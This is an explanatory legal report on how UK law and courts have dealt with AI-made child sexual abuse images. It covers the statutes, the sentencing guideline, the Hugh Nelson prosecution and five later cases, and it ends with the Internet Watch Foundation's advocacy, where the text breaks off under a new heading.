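# UK prosecutions for AI-made child abuse images and the Internet Watch Foundation's use of them

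## The law on computer-made abuse images before the first AI cases

Sexual images of children made with artificial intelligence were illegal in the United Kingdom before anyone was prosecuted for making them. The main statutes that cover such images date from 1978, 1988 and 2009, and since a 1994 amendment the law has covered images made without a camera. When AI cases began to reach the courts in 2023, it was therefore already settled that such material could be criminal. The open questions were which offence applied to a given image and how heavy the sentence should be. In one of these cases, Bolton Crown Court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years in October 2024. The maximum sentence is three years' imprisonment for one class of image and ten for another. For the most serious images, the recommended starting point is one year for possession and six for production.

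### Police, prosecutors and the IWF

In England and Wales, local police forces do much of the investigating. They seize devices, examine them and grade the images they find. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime across the country, also runs its own investigations and can pass a suspect to a local force. Beckie Rackham writes in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, an article about Greater Manchester Police's work on the Nelson case, that Nelson came to the force's notice through an NCA investigation into the use of AI in online child exploitation.

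The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides on the charges. A prosecution under section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, but any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent. Prosecutors decide from written descriptions from the police and, under the CPS guidance *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, view the images themselves only in exceptionally rare cases.

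The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity that takes reports of child sexual abuse images online, assesses them against UK law and works with police and hosting companies to remove them. The internet industry funds it; an old IWF statement, reposted on the website Melon Farmers, mentions a "Funding Council of industry members". According to that statement, the Ministry of Justice asked the charity in June 2009 to open its hotline to non-photographic images, and it did so from 6 April 2010, the day a new offence covering such images came into force. The IWF's deputy chief executive, Heidi Kempster, described its job as "finding and removing this material" in *Man who created computer-generated child sex abuse images convicted*, the CPS's press release on Nelson's guilty pleas. The IWF does not investigate or prosecute suspects, so its counts of criminal images reflect its own analysts'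 judgement, which a court may not have tested.

### Four classes of image

The Protection of Children Act 1978 is the core of the law in England and Wales. Section 1 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, to possess one with a view to distributing it, or to advertise one. A child is anyone under 18. The court applies an objective test of indecency, and the photographer's motive is irrelevant. Section 6 sets the maximum sentence at ten years. Merely possessing such a photograph is a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with a maximum of five years. Part II of the Criminal Justice and Court Services Act 2000 introduced both maximums, raising the one under the 1978 Act from three years.

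Parliament extended the Act to computer-made pictures through Part VII of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which added the "pseudo-photograph" from February 1995. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer graphics or any other means, that appears to be a photograph. If it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, so the prosecution does not have to identify a real child. The maximum sentences are the same as for a photograph.

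For most of its history, this provision applied in practice to doctored photographs. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, an academic article critical of how the law has grown, notes that until recent advances in AI, most computer-generated pictures looked like drawings or renderings and so failed the test of appearing to be a photograph. Prosecutors apply that test by considering how the image would look if printed. The CPS guidance now accepts that some high-quality AI images pass.

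An image that fails the test may still count as a photograph because of where it came from. Section 7(4A) of the 1978 Act covers a tracing or other image, made by electronic or any other means, that is neither a photograph nor a pseudo-photograph but "is derived from the whole or part of" one. A picture that nobody would mistake for a photograph can therefore carry the ten-year maximum sentence if the prosecution proves that its maker worked from a photograph. Much of the Nelson case depended on this provision.

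The remaining images fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a prohibited image of a child. It covers drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images, whether the child is real or imaginary. The threshold is higher than indecency, because the image must be pornographic, must have sexual content of a kind listed in the section, and must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Section 62 covers only possession, so making or sharing such an image is not a further offence under it, and prosecutors must use the older obscenity law for publication.

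On paper these classes do not overlap. The 2009 Act excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs from its definition of an image. The CPS guidance reads the exclusion as covering derived images too, and warns prosecutors not to charge section 62 by mistake. For an AI-made picture, the first question is therefore whether it looks like a photograph. If it doesn't, the next is whether the prosecution can show that it came from one. The case drops to the three-year offence only if both answers are no.

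Ministers have sometimes described the law more broadly. The Solicitor General, Ellie Reeves, said in *Offences against Children* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the law on indecent images already covers "any sexualised images of children produced by AI". This is true of realistic images and of images made from a photograph. A cartoon-style image with no traceable source falls under the 2009 Act, and only if it meets that Act's higher threshold. All of these offences concern images. Parliament first created an offence aimed at image-generating tools in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

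### Why downloading counts as "making"

The same 1994 amendment added the verb "to make" to the 1978 Act, and some lawyers at first thought it applied only to pseudo-photographs. The Court of Appeal took a wider view in *R v Bowden*, reported in 2000. The defendant had downloaded indecent photographs for his own use. According to the judgment on BAILII, the Crown did not accuse him of distributing anything or of creating any image that did not already exist. His counsel argued that he possessed the photographs but had not made them. The court disagreed because his computer now held an image that had not been there before.

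In 2002, in *R v Smith; R v Jayson*, the court applied the same reasoning to a man who opened images attached to emails and to another who viewed them on web pages. The CPS now lists receiving an image through social media, even without asking for it, as conduct that can amount to making one.

*The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* persuasively explains why the law stretched the ordinary meaning of "making" to cover downloading. At the time of *Bowden*, the maximum sentence was six months for possession and three years under the 1978 Act, and prosecutors "almost certainly" wanted the heavier penalty. They had less reason to charge making after Parliament raised the maximum for possession to five years in 2000. In *R v Oliver* in 2002, the Court of Appeal told judges to treat downloading as possession when sentencing, but it left *Bowden* in place, so a downloader is still guilty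 of making.

The wide reading of "making" also deprives some defendants of a defence. The article gives a hypothetical example of two men who obtain the same picture, one by post and the other by download. The first faces a possession charge and can try to prove that he had a legitimate reason for having the picture. The second faces a charge of making, to which that defence does not apply, and must rely on the prosecutor's discretion.

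A conviction for "making" indecent images does not establish that the offender created any, which matters when reading about AI cases. Official statistics have the same ambiguity. *Offences involving indecent images of children*, a review by Hamilton and Belton (2022) for the Scottish Sentencing Council, found that between 2010 and 2020 Scottish courts jailed 31% of people convicted of making, 31% of those convicted of possession and 62% of those convicted of distribution. It suggests this is because many of the "making" cases were downloads.

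### The sentencing guideline

Sentencing distinguishes between kinds of conduct that the offence of making groups together. Courts in England and Wales must follow the guidelines of the Sentencing Council, an independent body. Its *Sexual Offences Definitive Guideline*, in effect since April 2014, covers offences under the 1978 Act and section 160 together. A judge first places the images in one of three categories: A for penetrative sexual activity, B for other sexual activity and C for other indecent images. The judge then decides whether the offender possessed, distributed or produced them. The category and the conduct determine a starting point and a range, within which the judge weighs aggravating and mitigating factors before any reduction for a guilty plea.

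The table shows the top and bottom of the scale, with the range in brackets.

| | Possession | Distribution | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 1 year (26 weeks to 3 years) | 3 years (2 to 5 years) | 6 years (4 to 9 years) |
| Category C | High-level community order (medium-level community order to 26 weeks) | 13 weeks (high-level community order to 26 weeks) | 18 months (1 to 3 years) |

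The category A figures for possession come from the law firm JD Spicer Zeb, and those for distribution come from *Sentencing in Indecent Image Offences* by another firm, Olliers. The remaining figures come from Court of Appeal judgments. For possession of category B images, the starting point is 26 weeks' custody, and the range is from a high-level community order to 18 months' custody.

The Court of Appeal was still using the category C figures in March 2026, in *R v Alexander Johnston* (2026). The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2026* (2026), a consultation scheduled to run from 9 September to 2 December, listed no proposal aimed specifically at this guideline. But a presumption in favour of suspending prison terms of 12 months or less took effect on 22 March 2026, according to the Council's notice on WiredGov, *Amendments to sentencing guidelines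 following the Sentencing Act 2026* (2026). The one-year starting point for possessing category A images is exactly at that limit, and the starting point for production is five years higher.

The sentencing guideline does not quite describe a person who turns one picture into another. It says production "includes the taking or making of any image at source", and it treats simple downloading as possession. In *R v Bateman* (2020) the Court of Appeal considered a man who had used a photograph of a real child to turn a lawful picture of adults into an unlawful one. His counsel argued that the production level was meant for people who record abuse, and that no abuse had taken place in this picture. The court answered that the word "includes" allows for other kinds of production, and that an image can begin as a download and become a different creation. It upheld his sentence of four years, reduced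 from six for his guilty pleas. The sentence covered all his offending, including voyeurism.

The judges did accept that filming the abuse of an actual child would be a more serious example of production, and they warned against letting one isolated production count skew a whole sentence. But *Bateman* put the creation of a new image at the upper level four years before *R v Jaycock* (2024) confirmed the approach, and its reasoning readily applies to someone who generates images with AI.

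However, a judge cannot sentence at the production level on background facts alone. Johnston had taken the photographs before the 1978 Act came into force, and he was convicted only of possessing them. The trial judge sentenced him as a producer, to 51 weeks. The Court of Appeal held that this punished him for something that was not an offence under the Act when he did it, and reduced the sentence to nine months.

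A Crown Court sentence does not bind any other court. A Court of Appeal ruling on a point of law binds the Crown Court and the magistrates' courts, which is why *Bowden* still governs what "making" means. Police and prosecutors elsewhere may copy the approach taken in the Nelson prosecution, but judges don't have to follow it, so the result is not binding case law, although Rackham describes it as "now stated case law".

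### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has its own Orders of 1978 and 1988 on indecent photographs, with the same maximum sentences of ten and five years. The prohibited-image offence in the 2009 Act also applies there, but the Sentencing Council's guidelines do not bind Northern Ireland's courts.

The law differs more in Scotland, where the main offences are in sections 52 and 52A of the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982. These also cover pseudo-photographs and carry penalties of up to ten years, but section 62 of the 2009 Act does not extend to Scotland. Scottish judges use the English guideline as a first reference, though Hamilton and Belton note that the courts there have repeatedly cautioned against applying it rigidly. The Scottish Sentencing Council's page *Indecent images of children*, last updated on 27 November 2026, lists a Scottish guideline as still in development.

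## The prosecution of Hugh Nelson, 2023 to 2024

Greater Manchester Police arrested Hugh Nelson, then aged 26, at his family's home near Bolton in June 2023. He had been making sexual images of children on commission for people in online chatrooms, basing some of them on ordinary photographs of real children. He said he had earned about £5,000 from this in 18 months. He had no previous convictions. Nelson pleaded guilty to 16 offences, and Judge Martin Walsh sentenced him at Bolton Crown Court in October 2024. The three most serious charges concerned messages in which he encouraged other people to rape children, although press coverage concentrated on the images.

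### From the first inquiry to the guilty pleas

The prosecuting barrister, David Toal, told the court that the case came out of Operation Influence, an investigation into the use of AI in the sexual exploitation of children. In May 2023, an undercover officer talked to Nelson in a chatroom that Nelson ran (Hurst, 2024, *Man who created computer-generated child abuse images jailed for 18 years*). Nelson told the officer that he took commissions, and sent some images. Police identified him by tracing his customers' payments (Rackham). Most of those customers were relatives, family friends or neighbours of the children in the photographs they sent him.

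The CPS initially authorised five charges. Nelson admitted them at Bolton Magistrates' Court on 3 July 2023, within weeks of his arrest. Police kept examining his devices and found more images, along with conversations about abusing children. On 27 February 2024 the CPS added eleven charges, three of them for messages to three different people. He pleaded guilty to all eleven at the Crown Court on 9 August. The CPS said then that sentencing would be on 25 September, but the hearing took place on 28 October.

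The full list of counts comes from the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

| Guilty plea | Offence | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Distributing indecent photographs of children | 4 |
| 3 July 2023 | Publishing an obscene article | 1 |
| 9 August 2024 | Intentionally encouraging or assisting the rape of a child under 13 | 3 |
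| 9 August 2024 | Attempting to cause a child under 16 to engage in sexual activity | 1 |
| 9 August 2024 | Distributing indecent photographs of children | 3 |
| 9 August 2024 | Making indecent photographs of children | 3 |
| 9 August 2024 | Possessing prohibited images of children | 1 |

The CPS did not say what the obscene article was. It may well have been a non-photographic image, since prosecutors use obscenity law when someone shares one.

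### The sentence

Judge Walsh passed an extended sentence of 18 years in prison followed by six years on licence. Nelson can ask the Parole Board for release after 12 years, two thirds of the prison term. If the Board refuses, he may serve the full 18. The judge also made an indefinite sexual harm prevention order, and Nelson must stay on the sex offenders register for life.

Some accounts differ from the CPS figures, which are more reliable. BBC News' *Man who made 'depraved' child images with AI jailed* reported 18 years "including six years on licence". Rackham writes that Nelson went to prison for "over 20 years", presumably adding the prison term and the extra licence to get 24.

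A judge can impose an extended sentence only after finding that the offender is dangerous. The Probation Service had placed Nelson in its highest category of risk. His barrister, Bob Elias, said Nelson was lonely and isolated, wanted validation more than money, and had earned fairly little. Nelson had also written to the judge to apologise. But Judge Walsh told him that he had sent out the images "for financial gain" and with no concern for what might follow, and called his communications with other users "utterly chilling".

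According to ITV News' *'Dangerous and depraved' man who used AI to create images of child* (2024), Judge Walsh said it was "impossible to know" whether anyone had abused a child because of Nelson's encouragement, and did not sentence him on the basis that a rape had happened. Nelson's guilty pleas established that he intended to encourage a rape, which is enough for the offence even if nobody acts on the encouragement.

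The case had victims, even though there was no proof that anyone had physically assaulted a child. Police identified children from images on Nelson's devices and found others at risk through his online contacts, according to Business Manchester's *Man who made AI child abuse images jailed for 18 years* (2024). Police also passed evidence to agencies in countries including France, Italy and the United States. Carly Baines, a detective on the case, spoke of further arrests in a statement printed in Davies's *Bolton man jailed for 18 years after creating computer-generated indecent images* (2024).

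### How cartoon-like images came to count as photographs

Nelson made his images with 3D modelling software, and Rackham describes them as "cartoon-looking". This was a problem for the police because an image that is obviously not a photograph cannot be a pseudo-photograph. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* cites *R v Goodland*, reported in 2000, for that rule. The usual charge would therefore have been possession of prohibited images, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. Police thought charging him only with this would be "a disservice to the victims", because the content was so extreme and was based on photographs of real children.

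The solution was section 7(4A) of the 1978 Act, the provision on images derived from photographs. Police and the CPS agreed on a way of sorting the images:

1. If officers could follow an image from a real photograph to the finished product, they treated it as an indecent photograph.
2. If they did not have the photograph, but a conversation or other digital evidence showed that Nelson had worked from one, they did the same.
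3. If they had neither, they asked whether the image looked like a photograph. They graded it as indecent if it did and as prohibited if it did not.

The appearance test came last, although it is the more obvious place to start. The order does not affect the result, because an image falls under the 1978 Act if it meets any one of the tests.

According to Rackham, police classed as indecent 1,807 images that Nelson had made and 119 that he had distributed in eight chats. Another 1,391 images on his devices counted only as prohibited images because police could not trace them to a photograph. Leaving out the 119, which may overlap with the 1,807, prohibited images made up about 43% of the total. Two pictures in the same style could therefore fall under different offences, with a maximum sentence of ten years for indecent images and three for prohibited ones, depending on whether police could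 show that the picture had started as a photograph of a real child.

The public statements make this reasoning less clear. In the statement Davies printed, the police said the four distribution counts from July 2023 concerned "pseudo photographs", whereas the CPS listed "photographs". The CPS wording fits section 7(4A). The police wording would be right only if those four counts involved more realistic pictures. They may have, since Jeanette Smith, a specialist prosecutor at the CPS, said in August 2024 that Nelson had created "realistic images". But Rackham's description is more convincing for the material as a whole, because police and prosecutors would not have needed section 7(4A) to charge the images as indecent if most of them had looked like photographs.

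### How much of the sentence was for the images

Many headlines presented Nelson's 18-year sentence as punishment for AI images. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI to make child* is typical, although the article mentions that he also admitted encouraging the rape of a child. Neither the CPS nor the court reporters gave the term for each count, so the published accounts don't show how many of the 18 years were for images.

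No single image count could have produced Nelson's extended sentence of 18 years in prison and six on licence. Making or distributing an indecent photograph carries at most ten years, and in an extended sentence the prison term and extra licence on a single count must together stay within the maximum for that offence. Encouraging the rape of a child under 13 could have produced that sentence, because it carries the same maximum as the rape itself, life imprisonment.

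Judge Walsh probably built the 18-year sentence around the three encouragement counts and took the images into account in setting its length. The judge could in theory have reached 18 years by making Nelson serve terms for several image counts one after another, but this is much less likely. The guideline range for producing the most serious images ends at nine years, before any reduction for a guilty plea, and judges must keep the total for a group of offences in proportion. The images clearly mattered, and the judge said there seemed to be "no limit to the depth of depravity" in them. Still, the sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for only making AI images.

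### Whether the case set a precedent

Police made strong claims about the case's importance. The Independent's *Paedophile who made 'chilling' AI child abuse images jailed in landmark case* quotes Baines as saying it would "set a precedent for future cases". The following year Rackham called it a "landmark ruling" and case law. Even Exchange Chambers' *"Landmark" prosecution for David Toal* (2024), an announcement from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, attributes the word "landmark" to the police.

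Crown Court decisions are not binding, and this case contained no contested ruling. Nelson pleaded guilty, accepting that the images charged as indecent photographs met the legal definition. No jury had to decide whether a cartoon-like figure modelled on a child's photograph is "derived from" it, and no reported argument addressed how much of the photograph must carry over into the new image. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a judgment in the case. A judge may have refused him permission to appeal without a published decision, but that would not have created a precedent.

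During the case, one police force and the CPS agreed on a working method, and section 7(4A) gives other forces good grounds to adopt it. The section applies however someone makes the image, so UK law hardly needed to mention this use of computer programs specifically. Baines called the case "a real test of the legislation" because the law did not do so. A future defendant who pleads not guilty could still dispute how the section applies.

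Outsiders have little chance of checking how police and prosecutors reached their decisions. In June 2026 someone asked Greater Manchester Police for its custody records, incident logs and investigation reports on Nelson. The force confirmed that it held some of this material but refused to release it, citing the protection of investigative methods, the risk of further distress to victims and the privacy of individuals (Greater Manchester Police, *Freedom of Information Request Reference No: 01/FOI/26/016999/T*, 2026). The public account of the charging decisions therefore rests largely on Rackham's article.

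### What was new, and the question of skill

Baines called the case "a first in our area" and a landmark nationally. Retellings that make it the first of its kind in the country overstate its novelty. Two days after the sentence, Peters (2024) wrote in *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences* that courts had already dealt with a number of people for making abuse images with AI. Peters, who works for a firm of defence solicitors, called the Nelson case "one of the first" to link such images to real children.

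People had combined children's photographs with other pictures well before the Nelson case. The defendant in *Bateman* had done so by 2020. In *Jaycock*, the offender used software to put children's faces, taken from photographs he held lawfully, onto pornographic pictures of adults. 5SAH's *Matthew Ness appears in key judgment in R v Jaycock* (2024), a note from the chambers of a barrister in that appeal, is dated two months before Nelson's sentence. The composites in *Jaycock* were pseudo-photographs, so the prosecution did not need to rely on their origin. The Nelson case was unusual because the prosecution used section 7(4A) for a large number of computer-made images that did not look like photographs.

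AI also had a smaller part in the case than the headlines suggest. Nelson used a 3D modelling program, of a kind normally used for games and animation, with an added AI function that transferred a face from a photograph to a model. Nothing in the police or court accounts suggests that he used a text-to-image model, which produces a whole picture from a written description. The CPS headline in August 2024 referred to a man who "created computer-generated child sex abuse images", while its October announcement said he had "used AI technology". Both descriptions are accurate, but the earlier one better describes how he worked. The software company told ABC News that its licence forbids using the program to make such material.

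Sources also disagree about how skilled Nelson was. Rackham writes that he had no graphic design or illustration experience before he started, and concludes that AI and computer software are "taking away the need to have a particular skill". But the court heard that he had a master's degree in graphics. ITV News, Hurst and ABC News report the degree, while BBC News and Exchange Chambers call him a graphic design student.

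Both versions could be true if he began making the images before he studied the subject, but none of the reports gives the dates of his degree. The court's version deserves more weight because several outlets reported it from the hearing and the prosecuting barrister's chambers gave a similar description. Rackham, a media officer for the force, was writing seven months later.

The conflict matters because Rackham uses Nelson as an example of how easily someone with no creative background can now produce this material. A case involving a graphics graduate who used a 3D modelling program is weak evidence for that. The claim may well be true of tools that make a finished picture from a few words, but the evidence has to come from cases in which untrained people used them.

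## Sentences in AI image cases, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Jaycock* that someone who alters pictures to make a new abuse image should generally be sentenced as a producer. For the most serious images, the starting point for production is six times as long as for possession. Even so, the sentences in five AI cases publicised between 2024 and 2026 ranged from a suspended term to four years in prison with an extended licence. Much of the difference came from the charges, the offender's record and his other crimes.

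### How altered pictures came to count as production

*Bateman*, the 2020 ruling that making a face-swapped image can count as production, contradicted *R v Norval* (2015). In *Norval*, a Crown Court judge had sentenced a man as a producer on similar facts. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had produced the images "in a technical sense", but said that judges should treat pseudo-photographs made from other sources as possession. Nobody told the court about *Norval* when it heard *Bateman*, according to 5SAH, and no lawyer appeared for the Crown.

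Bateman's counsel had some authority for seeking the lower level. In *Oliver*, the 2002 case on which the guideline builds, the court had said that seriousness increases with the offender's "proximity to, and responsibility for, the original abuse". The Court of Appeal replied that a single image can involve both possession and production, and that the judge should consider how much of it the offender merely downloaded and how much he created. Bateman's counsel accepted this during the hearing and argued instead that the image was at the very bottom of the production level and that the judge had given it too much weight.

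In *Jaycock*, the Court of Appeal had to choose between *Norval* and *Bateman*. The case concerned eleven composite images, eight of them in category A, according to the Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*. Basildon Crown Court sentenced Jaycock to three years and four months for the category A images and another six months for the rest. On appeal, his barrister, Matthew Ness, asked the court to follow *Norval*, relying on a 1944 authority that allows it to choose between its own conflicting decisions. The Weekly Law Reports' *Rex v Jaycock* (2024) lists Lord Justice Holroyde and two High Court judges as the panel. They preferred *Bateman* and dismissed the appeal.

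Their main reason was that Jaycock had created new indecent images, which was substantially more serious than downloading another person's image for his own use. A judge should generally treat creating new images as production. But they kept one part of *Norval*. Making a pseudo-photograph involves less culpability and harm than photographing the actual abuse of a child, so judges should consider a lower sentence within the production range.

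Ness later criticised this reasoning on the 5SAH website. *Bateman* had described an image that the offender downloads, and therefore "possessed", before turning it into something worse. In all three cases, however, the source pictures were lawful, so the offenders did not possess an indecent image until they combined them. *Jaycock* treats combining them as production. Ness concludes that the court kept the rigid division it had rejected in *Bateman* and only changed the default from possession to production.

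He is right about the flaw in *Bateman*, but it does not help someone in Jaycock's position. If no indecent image existed before the offender made one, production describes his conduct better than possession. A hybrid makes more sense when someone alters a picture that was already illegal.

None of the three appeals concerned an image generated from a written description. The reasoning in *Jaycock* fits such images at least as well, because there is no earlier picture that the offender could merely have possessed. It is less clear how far a judge should reduce the sentence when the image shows no real child. The court recommended a reduction in a case involving real children's faces, and a defendant whose images show no real child could argue for a larger one.

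### What the choice of level is worth

A guilty plea at the first opportunity normally reduces a sentence by one third. An offender who pleads guilty at that stage to making a single category A image would therefore receive four years, based on the six-year starting point for production. If the judge treats the same image as possession, the starting point is one year and he would receive eight months, a term short enough for the new presumption in favour of suspension to apply.

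The adjustment in *Jaycock* only partly closes this gap. The production range for category A begins at four years, which an early guilty plea would reduce to two years and eight months. Jaycock received three years and four months for his category A images. If that reflects the full reduction for his plea, his sentence before the reduction was five years, one year below the starting point.

The judge's choice also depends on the charge. "Making" covers both downloading and creating, so a judge can sentence a conviction for it at either level. A conviction for simple possession under the 1988 Act gives the judge less choice. The Court of Appeal explained the underlying principle in *Johnston*, the March 2026 case about old photographs. A court cannot sentence someone for an offence that he has neither admitted nor been convicted of.

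*Johnston* drew on *R v Marshall* (2023), in which a man pleaded guilty to making images by downloading them. He then admitted in an interview for his pre-sentence report that he had sent images to other people. The judge sentenced him to 30 months, at the level for distribution, although prosecutors had not charged him with distribution. The Court of Appeal quashed the sentence.

The court in *Johnston* did not weaken *Jaycock*. It restated the earlier ruling without criticism and declined to use the production level only because of when Johnston took the photographs. Before mitigation and the guilty plea, it set the sentence at one year, which is above the normal range for possessing category C images, because he had abused a position of trust and kept the photographs for decades. A possession sentence can therefore be well above the starting point, although it remains far below the usual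 sentence for producing category A images.

### Five publicised cases

All five men in the table pleaded guilty. The details come from Sky News' *Paedophile who used AI in attempt to blackmail children has 'lenient' punishment* (2024) for Neil Darlington, the National Crime Agency's *Man who stockpiled over 43,000 indecent images of children sentenced* for Charles Cornelius, Sussex Police for James Castell, Essex Police for Adam Evans, and Enfield Dispatch's *Enfield man jailed for creating explicit images of women and children* (2026) for Zafer Dogan.

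| Offender | Date and court | Reported image charges | Real children in the AI images? | Other offending or record | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington | June 2024, Stoke Crown Court; 21 August 2024, Court of Appeal | Making indecent images | Unclear; he altered pictures of clothed girls, but his intended victims were police decoys | Blackmail; ten offences in all | 1 year, increased to 3 years |
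| Cornelius | 11 December 2025, Chester Crown Court | Not itemised; arrested for possession, making and distribution | Not stated | Two self-written manuals on child abuse | 3 years 6 months |
| Castell | 19 December 2025, Lewes Crown Court | Possessing indecent images (3 counts), possessing a prohibited image, distributing an indecent image | Not stated | None reported | 18 months, suspended for 2 years |
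| Evans | 15 May 2026, Chelmsford Crown Court | Making indecent images (9 counts) | Not stated; officers called the images highly realistic | Convictions in 2019 for attempted child sexual offences | 4 years in prison and 3 years' extended licence |
| Dogan | 24 September 2026, Wood Green Crown Court | Making indecent images | Yes, from photographs he took in public | Extreme pornography on his phone; no separate charge reported | 2 years 4 months |

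The number of images does not reliably predict the sentence. Evans had 13 images and received the longest prison term of the five. Castell had more than 3,800, including 640 in category A, and did not go to prison. Cornelius had over 43,000 and received a sentence six months shorter than Evans's.

### Why the sentences differ

Evans's record probably accounts for much of his sentence. He was already a registered sex offender, and a sexual harm prevention order from 2019 placed him under regular police monitoring. Officers also found a device he had failed to register. His earlier attempts to commit offences against children are strong evidence of the dangerousness that an extended sentence requires.

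A four-year sentence after a guilty plea is also above the whole range for possession, so the judge probably sentenced Evans as a producer. A full one-third reduction would bring the six-year starting point for category A down to four years. But Essex Police did not publish the category of the images or the size of the reduction, and Evans pleaded guilty at the Crown Court, where the reduction is often smaller.

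An officer on the case said that using AI "is treated just as seriously as using actual photographs". That is correct for the choice of charge, because the Crown Prosecution Service applies the same law to both, but for sentencing the statement needs the qualification from *Jaycock*.

Castell's five charges were three of possessing indecent images, one of possessing a prohibited image and one of distribution. None was for making an image, although Sussex Police announced that he had been sentenced "for creating child sex images using AI" and officers had found software on his devices that generates images from text. On the principle in *Marshall* and *Johnston*, the judge could not simply sentence him as the producer of images that prosecutors had charged only as possession.

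Castell's guilty plea may have kept him out of prison. He entered it at the magistrates' court, which normally reduces a sentence by a third. With that reduction, his 18-month sentence would have been 27 months without the plea, and courts at the time could suspend only sentences of two years or less. The judge also ordered 240 hours of community work, rehabilitation activity and a ten-year sexual harm prevention order that restricts his use of digital devices.

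A case with no reported use of AI suggests how much distributing images can add to a sentence. Solicitors Journal's *R v Bornes* describes a student with just under 4,000 images, about as many as Castell had. But 1,058 were in category A, and Bornes had distributed 22 category A images. The Sussex announcement links Castell to the distribution of one image. Oxford Crown Court started from a sentence of three and a half years and jailed Bornes for 28 months after his guilty plea. The Court of Appeal upheld that sentence in June 2026. Bornes was 20 or 21 when he offended, so youth does not explain why Castell received the lighter sentence.

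Dogan also received 28 months, for very different conduct. He had photographed women and children in public without their knowledge and used AI to make the pictures sexually explicit. Police found more than 5,000 photographs of women and girls on his phone, and about 1,800 indecent images of children and extreme pornographic images. If he received a full one-third reduction, the judge started from three and a half years, six months below the bottom of the range for producing category A images. The images he made may have been in a lower category, or the judge may have allowed for mitigation. The press reports give neither the category nor the judge's reasons.

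Cornelius's sentence is even harder to break down. The National Crime Agency identified him through a linked account that had uploaded ten indecent images in 2022. Officers then found the main collection, which included AI-generated images, and the two manuals. Possessing such a manual is a separate offence under the Serious Crime Act 2015. He had also taught young children in several countries. The agency did not say how many of the 43,000 images were AI-generated or what sentence the judge imposed for each offence, so his three and a half years cannot be used as a guide to sentences for AI images.

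The same caution applies to Darlington, whose main offence was blackmail. He threatened to send altered pictures to the families and friends of two girls he believed were 11 and 14. On appeal, Lord Justice Bean counted the indecent photographs among the "lesser offences", though he said they covered a considerable period and quantity. In both this case and Nelson's, where the charges included encouraging rape, the headlines were about AI, but the most serious charge concerned what the offender did to other people or asked them to do.

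### Challenging a lenient sentence

The Solicitor General, one of the government's law officers, referred Darlington's one-year sentence to the Court of Appeal under the unduly lenient sentence scheme. Her barrister, Suki Dhadda, said that Darlington had persisted with his demands even when the supposed children expressed fear. Darlington's barrister, Robert Holt, answered that the sentence "might seem lenient" but was not unduly so. He also cited prison overcrowding and said that Darlington had learned his lesson.

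Holt was relying on a real legal distinction. The Court of Appeal increases a sentence only if it falls outside the range that a judge could reasonably have considered appropriate, not merely because its own judges would have passed a longer one. In this case the court found that the sentence fell outside that range, and tripled it. It allowed a modest reduction because the two girls did not exist, but held that the need to reflect the remaining offences, including the photographs, offset this (Sky News).

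The scheme covers blackmail whether or not the offender used AI, so Darlington's case did not test whether AI images qualify on their own. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government would extend the scheme to victims of technology-assisted child sexual abuse. Reeves, the Solicitor General, replied that it already included sexualised AI images of children, because the law on indecent images covers them. Her reasoning does not apply to pictures that count only as prohibited images.

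Dogan's sentence was an obvious candidate for review. The Metropolitan Police called it disappointing, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki*. Prosecutors had opposed bail three times, but between his guilty plea and his sentence the courts bailed Dogan to the address where much of his offending had taken place.

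There is no public report that the law officers referred the sentence for review by the court. The usual 28-day limit for doing so ended on 22 October 2026. If they made no referral, that would not show whether they thought the sentence lenient or severe. Without the image categories, an outsider cannot say whether a referral would have succeeded.

### How the offenders used AI

The clearest pattern in these cases is that offenders altered ordinary photographs. Nelson's customers sent him pictures of children they knew, while Dogan photographed strangers. Police had identified only a limited number of the people in Dogan's pictures when the court sentenced him, and they appealed for others to come forward. Someone can therefore become a victim without having met the offender or put a photograph online.

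Darlington used altered pictures as a threat. False pictures can still frighten a child, who may fear that family and friends will believe them. The recipients of these threats were decoys, but he believed that he was frightening two real girls.

Wholly generated images are harder to identify from the published accounts. The text-to-image software on Castell's devices suggests he made some, and Cornelius had kept the written instructions used to create his. Evans obtained his 13 images through an AI app, but Essex Police did not say whether the app worked from photographs.

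Offenders with AI images often had other abuse material too. Cornelius had both AI-generated images and images already known to the authorities. Some of Castell's collection dated from 2016, years before text-to-image tools became widely available, so AI seems to have added to an existing interest in abuse images. His case is weak evidence on whether AI draws in people who would not otherwise have offended, since someone with a large older collection may be more likely to come to police attention.

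These cases include only offenders whom the police caught and whose cases a police force, agency or newspaper chose to publicise. Severe or novel cases are more likely to be publicised, and Sussex Police promoted Castell's as one of the first in the county. Five such cases are enough to establish that a kind of offending occurs, but not to estimate how common it is or the average sentence.

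## How the IWF argued from the cases, 2023 to 2026

The IWF first warned about AI images in June 2023, the month police arrested Nelson. Its first report followed in October, a year before his sentence, and relied on a count of images from the dark web. The charity began citing court cases only in 2024. It argued that the images were lifelike, that they harmed real children, that people who viewed them might go on to abuse a child, and that the law had to cover the tools as well as the images. Nelson's case strongly supports only the claim about harm to real children. Most of the other evidence comes from the IWF's own counts, which are easy to misread.

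### From a forum count to the Nelson case

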